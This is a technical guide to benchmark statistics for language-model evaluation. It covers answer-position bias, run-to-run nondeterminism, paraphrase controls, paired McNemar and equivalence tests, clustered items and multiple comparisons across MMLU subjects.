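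A preference for answer letters can affect confident answers too. An AUC of 0.85 leaves many exceptions, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that averaging over rotations changed some high-confidence answers. An evaluator should therefore measure the preference with the model and prompt in use, however capable the model is.

### What correction and averaging each fix

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that combines each ordering with its reverse. This second method multiplies the probabilities the model gives each option in the two orders, then picks the option with the largest product. An option at A in one order is at D in the other, so the method cancels out a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A and D over B and C.

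These are averages over the benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are calculated here from the published results.

| | No correction | PriDe | Ordering plus reverse | PriDe, then reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | −0.8 points | −15.0 points | −15.7 points |
| Typical change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy range across correct letters | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points | 5.3 points |
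| Model pairs that swap rank between orders | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 points | +2.9 points |
| Change in items with the same wrong answer in every rotation | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe mostly changes which options the model picks when its answers are unstable. Combining an ordering with its reverse stops many of these answers from changing, but about two in five of the items that stopped flipping settled on a wrong answer. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong answer was the option the model had already chosen most often. A lower flip rate therefore doesn't prove that the model's answers have improved.

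Combining all four rotations goes further by giving one answer per item, which removes disagreement among those rotations, but other orders can still produce a different answer. Khan and colleagues compared the combined answer from four rotations with the combined answer from the four reversed ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two differed on 15% of items, down from 28% for single orders.

### Measuring it under both prompts

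The evaluator can reuse the four rotations recommended for the subject table, but needs to run them under both prompts. For each prompt, the report should give the mean accuracy over the rotations, the flip rate, the positional skew and the letter chosen most often on items that flip. Rotations mostly keep neighbouring options together, so adding the reversed order is a useful extra check. The skew calculation should exclude answers from the reversed order unless all four reversed rotations are included.

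Skew is unreliable when few items flip. With 10 flipping items there are only 40 answers, and answers chosen without any letter preference would still have a skew of about 0.07 by chance. With 40 flipping items, this chance skew is about 0.03.

Averaging each prompt's accuracy over the four rotations is usually enough to compare two prompts on one model. This removes any advantage from an uneven answer key without combining the answers or estimating a preference. If an eight-point gap in the published order shrinks to one point in the averages, most of the gap depended on the positions of the correct answers.

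Correction is enough when the evaluator only needs the overall accuracy, the flip rate is low and the skew is high, as with Model Y. It is also the better choice when running every item four times takes too much compute, provided the model's letter probabilities are available. The evaluator should estimate the preference separately for each prompt. In a subject with 100 items, a 5% sample is only five items, so it's better to estimate the preference from the whole benchmark and check it against that subject.

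Model X's scores need to be averaged over different orderings of the answer options, because its letter preference is mild and correcting it would leave most of the flips in place. Averaging is also needed when the conclusion depends on the ranking of two models or on the answers to particular items. An evaluator who combines answers instead of averaging scores needs to do so for both prompts, because combining answers often raises accuracy by itself.

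## Comparing with repeat runs and harmless paraphrases

The new wording may still score higher after the evaluator has averaged both prompts over the four rotations. Some of the model's answers might have changed even without the new wording, so the evaluator needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the answers change when nothing important in the prompt does.

Running the original prompt again shows how much the answers vary on their own. Paraphrasing the prompt, with about as much text changed as in the edit being tested, shows how much the answers vary with any change of wording. Researchers can credit an effect to a particular edit only if it is larger than both kinds of variation.

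### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Many services choose each token at random, using the probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives the formula, which that 2025 paper uses to separate intended from unintended variation:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

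Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, called a logit, and $T$ is the temperature. The table applies the formula to an invented item on which the model gives B a slightly higher logit than C.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 54% | 43% | 1% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 76% | 24% | 0% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

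At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the answer is B every time, even though B's logit is only 0.12 above C's. That gap is the same at every temperature, and any edit that shifts it by more than 0.12 in C's favour will change the answer. Repeat runs at temperature zero therefore can't show which answers are nearly tied.

Even at temperature zero, a model's answers to the same prompt sometimes vary. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes several requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, concluded that hosted models vary mainly because server load changes, which changes the batch size.

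These rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small Qwen model's top choice at 32,640 points in a set of texts, running each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 points, all among the 4.3% where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. With a coarser number format that many models use, batching changed 320 choices.

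One changed token can change everything the model writes after it, so long answers are more likely to differ between runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier study in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch settings, even though the program always chose the most probable token.

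### Steady scores can hide unsteady answers

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran MMLU-Redux, the expert-checked version of MMLU, ten times at each of three temperatures. They called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. These are some of their results:

| Model | Temperature | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Items answered consistently |
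|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 0.1 points | 87% |

At temperature 1, the smallest model answered only half the items consistently, but its score barely changed between runs because gains and losses nearly cancelled out over several thousand items. On a subject with 100 items, the same model's score would have a standard deviation of about two points across runs.

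### Asking each question 100 times

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times under each of four prompts at temperature zero. The original prompt included the words "What is the correct answer to this question" and an instruction about the form of the reply. The second omitted this instruction. The other two kept it but began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

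The table shows the share of questions that GPT-4o passed under three standards, worked out here from the published differences from 25%.

| Prompt | Right at least 51 times | Right at least 90 times | Right all 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 36.1% | 30.1% |
| No instruction about form | 45.7% | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| Polite | 45.2% | 31.1% | 23.5% |
| Commanding | 48.7% | 32.6% | 22.0% |

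The original prompt did no better than the others when most answers to a question had to be right, but it led by about seven to nine points when all of them had to be. An evaluator who looked only at the majority results would have missed this difference in consistency.

Meincke and colleagues also report that neither model significantly beat random guessing when all 100 answers had to be right. They compared each result with 25%, which is the right baseline only if a model repeats its first guess instead of guessing afresh each time. A model at temperature zero can repeat a guess when options are nearly tied, so some of the 30.1% may be luck. Reordering the options would help identify the questions answered by luck.

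GPT-4o's overall results differed little between polite and commanding prompts, but its accuracy on some questions differed greatly. It answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with "I order you", and another 63 points less often. If the repeats were independent, the difference on a single question would have a standard deviation of at most seven points, so sampling can't explain differences that large, even if they are the most extreme among 198 questions. However, the experiment had no neutral rewording of the same length as a control, so it can't show that politeness caused them. A later study, *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help.

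### Mistakes on tasks a model can do

The unstable answers described so far could still be guesses among the options. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, shows that models can also be unreliable when they have no options to guess from. It contains 544 simple prompts in families of four, with each family built around one task. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is a sequence of five colours, which a model is unlikely to guess.

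The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet each of the five succeeded at least once in every family.

If a model answered 97% of prompts correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four prompts right in $0.97^4$, or 88.5%, of families. If its mistakes were all in families where it got every prompt wrong, the family score would stay at 97%. The observed average family score is much closer to 88.5%, so the mistakes were mostly scattered across tasks that the models could usually do.

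The benchmark overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five test models failed at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may not carry over to text-only questions. Still, they cast doubt on the know-or-guess assumption that a model always gets a known item right. If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each of 100 items, about six answers would change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

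### Paraphrasing as a control

Researchers often change one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that every such edit also changes the wording, and the new wording alone may affect the answer.

One study compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 medical questions from the benchmark MedQA, after removing questions where gender was clinically relevant. It swapped every gendered term in one version, such as "he" for "she", and paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence in another, changing about the same share of tokens. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, the gender swap flipped 14.9% of answers and the paraphrase flipped 14.1%. That is roughly 137 questions against 130, a difference that chance could easily produce.

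Without the paraphrase, the first figure would have looked like strong evidence that the model's diagnoses depended on gender. The result was less clear for a larger model with 70 billion parameters. Its flip rates were 7.4% for the gender change and 6.0% for the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference. Gender may have a real effect here, but the effect is much smaller than 7.4%.

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than human experts. It contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more uncertain or more colourful. Using two Llama models and five measures of change, Yang and colleagues made 120 comparisons between these edits and a paraphrase. Only five differences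 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with ten repeated answers to the original prompts, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than sampling would produce. Twelve of those 14 did not show significantly more change than the paraphrase control, so repeat runs alone would have suggested that the edits had an effect far more often. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

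If an edit changes the results no more than the control does, that is weak evidence that the edit has no effect, especially with only 100 cases. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which raises the noise floor and makes a real effect harder to detect. But the method can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's.

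### Matching the length of the edit

Changing more text usually flips more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one MedPerturb question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a long edit with a short paraphrase would therefore make the edit look unusually powerful, and comparing a short edit with a long paraphrase could hide the edit's effect.

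The size of an edit was the number of tokens it inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then wrote paraphrases until one came within half a percentage point of the edit's size, with up to 50 attempts. In one 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, swapping the gender changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

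This matching worked for 98% of the gender edits but for few of the longest style edits, some of which made the text several times longer. Where it failed, the paraphrase changed less text than the edit did, so the significant results for colourful language may be somewhat exaggerated.

A fixed extra sentence is a simpler control, but it isn't adjusted for the length of the edit. Yang and colleagues also tried adding "A family member came with me to the appointment." Against that control, several more of the style edits appeared to have significant effects.

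### Probabilities detect more than flips

A flip rate misses any change that leaves the same option on top. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

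Here $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probabilities of option $k$ before and after the edit, and $M_k$ is their average. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. It is 0.02 for the fall from 95% to 85%. Each item contributes a little evidence even if its answer stays the same. In simulations, the divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

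Comparing with paraphrases helped reveal a real gender effect in a test where two Qwen models had to decide whether 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, or about 31 biographies. The direction of the shift was much clearer, with the log-odds of "professor" falling by about 0.5 when a man's biography was changed to a woman's. That would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%, but most decisions were too one-sided for the shift to change the answer.

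An evaluator should also compare the direction of the changes. In a further test on 70 decisions about people, Yang and colleagues found that changing a person's stated race from white to Black raised a Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of their measures showed significantly more change than a paraphrase caused, but those measures ignored direction. A demographic edit shifts answers consistently in one direction, whereas the shifts from paraphrases may cancel out.

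The same applies to benchmark scores. Two edits could each flip 20 answers. If the first gains ten correct answers and loses two, while the second gains six and loses six, only the first changes the score. A shift in probabilities that flips no answers can't change the score, so probabilities are most useful for showing whether an edit has any effect.

### Noisy repeats can hide sensitivity to wording

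Subtracting repeat-run variation to isolate the effect of wording can understate that effect when the repeats are noisy. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature zero, its repeats always agree and its answers to the two wordings always differ, so rewording appears to lower agreement by 100 points. At temperature 1, two repeats agree 52% of the time and the two wordings agree 48% of the time. The apparent drop is now only four points, although rewording shifts the underlying probability by the same 20 points in both cases.

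Bellibatlu and colleagues found this problem in their study of grading models, which asked for each judgement twice under each of two wordings. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then inside an agent harness, a program that sent it the same items in batches of 50. These are its results for rating the coherence of summaries:

| | Run directly | Run in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeats | 99.8% | 68.4% |
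| Agreement between wordings | 79.2% | 56.0% |
| Apparent cost of rewording | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |

The model looked less sensitive to wording with the harness only because its repeat runs were so inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues decided not to interpret any result where repeats agreed less than 90% of the time. With enough repeats, an evaluator can instead compare how often the model gives each answer under the two wordings. In the invented example, this comparison would show the shift from 60% to 40% at temperature 1.

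### Running the four conditions

The evaluator should run all four conditions with the same items, option orders, temperature and readout. Alternating between them prevents a change in server load from affecting one condition more than the others. Here is a design for testing whether adding "Please" improves a score, with invented results on 100 items at temperature zero:

| Condition | Instruction | Flips from the original | Correct answers | What the comparison measures |
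|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Answer the following question." | – | 30 | Starting point |
| Original repeated | "Answer the following question." | 4 | 31 | Variation between identical runs |
| Paraphrase | "Now answer the following question." | 21 | 36 | Sensitivity to any edit of this length |
| Target edit | "Please answer the following question." | 24 | 38 | Effect of "Please", including general sensitivity to wording |

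Adding "Please" flipped 24 answers, compared with four from repeating the prompt and 21 from the paraphrase. It gained eight correct answers, close to the paraphrase's six, so there is little reason to credit politeness. If the paraphrase had flipped only five answers and scored 31, the evidence that "Please" helps would be much stronger, though it would still need a significance test on the paired items. A single paraphrase may also be unusual, so averaging several is safer.

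## Testing a change question by question

A rise from 30% to 38% on 100 questions is a net gain of eight correct answers, but the two scores do not show how many questions switched between right and wrong. With the new prompt, the model may have gained eight correct answers and lost none, or gained 22 and lost 14. The first result would be much stronger evidence of an improvement, so the evaluator has to compare the two runs question by question.

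### The paired table

Suppose the item-by-item comparison looks like this:

| | Right under the new prompt | Wrong under the new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under the old prompt | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Wrong under the old prompt | 22 | 48 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The net change is $(b-c)/n$, or 8 points here, where $b$ is the number of items gained, $c$ the number lost and $n$ the total. The 36 items that the model got right under only one prompt are called discordant. There are usually fewer discordant items than flips, because a switch from one wrong option to another counts as a flip but doesn't make the item discordant. A model that guesses at random among four options under each prompt changes its choice on 75% of items, but only 37.5% of items are discordant.

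A model's score can also stay the same while the items it gets right change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with versions compressed to use less memory, across 1,707 combinations of model and benchmark. The original and compressed versions had identical scores in 145 combinations, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

### McNemar's test

If the new prompt is neither better nor worse than the old one, a discordant item is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The statistician Quinn McNemar used this fact in 1947 to build a test that ignores all the other items. Its exact version treats each discordant item as a coin toss. When there are more gains than losses, the p-value is

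$$p = 2\sum_{j=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, if the two prompts are equally good. For 22 gains and 14 losses it is 0.24, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the same proportions on 1,000 items, 220 gains and 140 losses, it is about 0.00003.

The number of discordant items matters as well as the net change. All four results below are a rise from 30% to 38%:

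| Items | Gained | Lost | p-value | Standard error, paired | Standard error from two separate error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 2.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 22 | 14 | 0.24 | 5.9 points | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 220 | 140 | 0.00003 | 1.9 points | 2.1 points |

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided version of the test to check whether faster or smaller versions of a model had lost accuracy. A one-sided test counts splits in only one direction, which halves the p-value, so the evaluator must choose the direction before seeing the results.

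Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 items show why the balance of gains and losses matters more than their total. A compressed version that used 8-bit numbers got 1,106 items right that the original got wrong, and got 1,095 wrong that the original got right. Another version, which used 8-bit numbers only in the model's attention calculations, gained 1,042 items and lost 1,241. Each version differed from the original on about 9% of items, but only the second showed clear evidence of a drop in accuracy, of 0.8 points (p ≈ 0.00002).

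### Why separate error bars are the wrong comparison

An error bar usually shows the standard error of a score, which is how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew another set of questions. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4.6 points for the score of 30% and 4.9 for the score of 38%. If the two runs had used different questions, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{4.6^2 + 4.9^2}$, or 6.7 points.

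But both prompts used the same questions. A set with many easy questions raises both scores, so much of the variation between question sets disappears when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The standard error of the paired difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the second row of the table, the 95% intervals around the two scores run from 21% to 39% and from 28% to 48%. They overlap widely, yet the difference is significant in the paired test. Kübler and colleagues give a typical case for compressed models, in which accuracy is around 50% and 10% of items are discordant, meaning that only one of the two models answers them correctly. In that case, treating the two scores as independent overstates the standard error of their difference by a factor of about 2.2.

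Pairing helps less when the model is mostly guessing, because its lucky guesses in one run are unrelated to those in the next. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the noise in near-chance results on MMLU was close to what independent guessing would produce. The third row of the table shows the same problem, since pairing reduces the standard error only from 6.7 to 5.9 points.

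### How many items are enough

The variances of two independent runs add, so the difference between a pure guesser's two scores on 100 four-option items has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} = 0.061$$

or 6.1 points. Two such runs will differ by eight points or more about one time in five.

The evaluator can use this figure to plan a test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$. With one answer per item under each prompt and a small difference, it reduces to

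$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the expected share of discordant items. For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared sum is 7.85. The approximate numbers of items, calculated here, are:

| Change to detect | Model near chance (37.5% discordant) | 20% discordant | 10% discordant |
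|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7,360 | 3,930 | 1,960 |
| 5 points | 1,180 | 630 | 310 |
| 10 points | 295 | 160 | 80 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many items. On a subject with 100 items, the score of a model near chance would have to change by about 17 points for the test to detect it reliably. On the whole of MMLU, a change of about 1.4 points would be enough.

### Showing that two prompts are equivalent

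The 95% interval around the eight-point gain runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20, so the new prompt could be slightly worse, no different or much better. The p-value of 0.24 therefore doesn't show that the prompts are equally good.

To show that a difference is small, the evaluator must choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points either way. An equivalence test then uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out a gain larger than the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the 90% interval around the net change lies inside the margin. Suppose a new prompt gains 50 items and loses 45 out of 2,000. The 90% interval runs from −0.6 to +1.1 points, so the two prompts are equivalent within 2 points.

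A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than the other under McNemar's test. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all of them were within the benchmark's 10-point margin in an equivalence test. The languages count as equivalent only if 10 points is a reasonable margin.

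Singh calculated how many items such a test needs when the true difference is zero. For compressed models on MMLU, where 14% of items are typically discordant, a test with a margin of 2 points needed 2,164 items. With that many items, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of passing, but both must pass, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,000 items.

Researchers often don't state a numerical margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found no such margin for any of them.

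### Prompts and option orders on the LSAT

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) applied both kinds of test to the entrance exam for American law schools, which has five options per question. The study covers eight models that reason before answering, of which six are frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and two are small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

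Ku used 77 questions from the April 2025 exam and 1,037 from ten older exams. Each model answered them under three prompts: a plain request for the answer, an instruction to act as an expert and eliminate the options step by step, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. To compare the three accuracies, Ku used Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions.

On the 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed very sensitive to the prompt:

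| Questions | Plain question | Expert instructions | Letter only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 53.2% | 59.7% | 70.1% | .010 |
| 1,037 | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | .617 |

Asking for a bare letter raised the model's score by 17 points on the 77 questions, but on the larger set of 1,037, the same prompt scored half a point below the plain question. If the model answers a quarter of the questions correctly under only one of two equally good prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about six points on 77 questions and 1.6 points on 1,037. The larger set contains different questions, so Ku's results do not completely rule out an effect specific to the April exam. Chance is the simpler explanation, especially as this was the only significant result among the eight models.

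Ku also shuffled the options. The table shows the results on the 1,037 questions. The last column, calculated for this report, is the know-or-guess model's predicted share of discordant items, based on each model's original accuracy.

| Model | Original accuracy | Gained | Lost | Discordant | Predicted from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 2 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 3 | 4 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
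| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 6 | 5 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 11 | 14 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 15 | 17 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 129 | 130 | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 158 | 150 | 29.7% | 17.3% |

Shuffling changed the marks on 25% to 30% of items for the small models and on 0.5% to 6.2% for the frontier models. No model's accuracy changed by as much as one point, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The method could detect a real loss, since McNemar's test gave clear results when Ku switched off reasoning in two of the frontier models.

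For the frontier models, Ku established equivalence within a margin of 2 points in 43 of 54 prompt comparisons and 14 of 18 reordering comparisons. None of the small models' comparisons passed. The small models could not have passed the reordering comparisons on the full set of questions. Even if the 7-billion-parameter model had gained and lost the same number of correct answers, its 90% interval would have extended 2.8 points either way, wider than the margin. By the corrected calculation above, it would need about 6,400 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

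A margin of 2 points is wide for a frontier model that is nearly always right. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the questions wrong in the original order. Its error rate could rise to 3.2%, more than two and a half times as high, and still be within the margin.

### Balanced changes do not prove guessing

Ku concluded that the small models' changes were random rather than driven by the position of the options. Guessing would produce balanced gains and losses, but other behaviour can too. If a model tends to pick a particular letter, shuffling the options also produces balanced gains and losses when the answer key is balanced. A new prompt might also improve scores on calculations and lower scores on reading passages by the same amount.

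The LSAT results do not fit pure guessing well, because the two small models had about 70% more discordant items than the know-or-guess model predicts. Partial knowledge could explain this, since half of items are discordant when a model guesses between two options, compared with 32% when it guesses among five. Mistakes on questions that a model can usually answer would also add discordant items.

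Another experiment in the study supports the idea that the models had partial knowledge. Ku asked each question five times and took the most common answer. If a model guessed at random on every question it did not know, a majority vote would not help, because every option would be equally likely to win. But voting significantly raised the accuracy of both small models, from 58.7% to 62.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.9% to 68.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On some of the questions where their answers varied, the models must have been more likely to pick the correct option than any other.

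For both small models, the five answers also differed on more than half the questions, although the prompt and option order were the same. Much of the change after shuffling may therefore have been unrelated to the new order.

### Questions that come in groups

McNemar's test assumes that discordant items are independent. That assumption fails when several questions share a passage or are variants of one problem. Suppose 1,000 items consist of 100 problems with ten variants each, and the variants of a problem always change together. The 220 gains and 140 losses then amount to only 22 gains and 14 losses, and the correct p-value is 0.24 instead of 0.00003.

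Real groups are rarely so uniform, but the effect can still be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small Qwen model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

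Those figures are for single scores. When comparing two prompts, the evaluator needs to know whether gains and losses tend to occur together within a group. Miller's formula for this case first assigns each item a difference $d_i$, which is 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Writing $\bar{d}$ for the net change, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

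where $g$ runs over the groups. If the items in a group change in the same direction, their deviations add up before the squaring, and the standard error grows. The LSAT's reading questions also share passages, and Ku's tests do not adjust for it, so the results for those questions may be somewhat less certain than they look.

The correction is unreliable when there are only a few groups. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole groups, on the ten-template sets. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

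### Small samples

The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, by which an average over many independent items is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these error bars on thousands of simulated small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the intervals did worse on smaller benchmarks. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

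For a single model's accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative available in common software, or a Bayesian interval. For the difference between two models on the same questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tested were too narrow in small samples, so they recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. The intervals above for the 100-item example are therefore probably a little too narrow.

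The exact McNemar test, by contrast, is too cautious when there are few discordant items. With five, even five gains and no losses gives a p-value of 0.06. GPT-5 had only five discordant items when Ku shuffled the options on 1,037 questions, so the exact test could not have found a significant difference. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For seven gains and one loss, this lowers the p-value from 0.07 to 0.04. For 22 gains and 14 losses, it lowers the p-value from 0.24 to 0.19, which is still not significant.

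### Repeated answers are not new questions

Asking each of 100 questions ten times produces 1,000 answers, but to only 100 questions. If a model gave the same answers every time, the 22 gains and 14 losses would become 220 and 140, and the p-value would fall to 0.00003 although the evaluator had learned nothing new. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way because answers to the same question are not independent.

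The correct method is to average each item's results under each prompt and compare the averages. If the model gets an item right in three of four runs under the old prompt and in all four under the new one, the difference for that item is 0.25. The standard error of the net change is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. McNemar's test requires a single right or wrong result for each item, but Kübler and colleagues offer a permutation test that also works with fractions. Such a test randomly swaps the two prompts' results within each item many times and counts how often the net change is at least as large as the observed one.

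Repeated runs can still make a test more sensitive. Wang separates the variation in a model's answers to the same question from the variation between questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant, but 2 to 4 points are enough after averaging. Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for averaging because, as Miller shows, it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which more runs cannot reduce.

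The four rotations of the options, recommended above for each prompt, are repeated answers of this kind. If a model only guesses, and picks afresh each time, averaging its scores over the rotations halves the standard deviation of the difference between two prompts on 100 items, from 6.1 to 3.1 points. Guessing could plausibly explain an eight-point gain when the options appear in a single order, but it is unlikely to explain the same gain in the averaged scores.

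## Allowing for many prompts and many subjects

The tests so far assume that the evaluator chose one subject and one new prompt before seeing any results. In practice, evaluators often compare two prompts on all 57 MMLU subjects and pick out the subjects whose scores changed most, or try many prompts and report the best result. Every extra comparison makes it more likely that a large difference will appear by chance.

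### Swings across 57 subjects

If a new prompt changes nothing and the evaluator tests each of 57 subjects at the 5% level, about three subjects will look significant by chance ($57 \times 0.05 = 2.85$). The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{57}$, or 95%. The exact McNemar test produces somewhat fewer false alarms, because its actual false-alarm rate is usually below 5%.

The swings can also be large. For a model that guesses on 100 four-option items, the standard deviation calculated above is 6.1 points, so about 12 of the 57 subjects would move by eight points or more. The largest swing, up or down, would average about 2.55 standard deviations, or 16 points.

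A subject picked for its large swing will usually move back when the evaluator tests it again. It probably stood out partly because luck pushed it in that direction, and the luck will not repeat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this in systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best. Applied to subjects, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true change}] = \bar{d} + h^2 (d - \bar{d}), \qquad h^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

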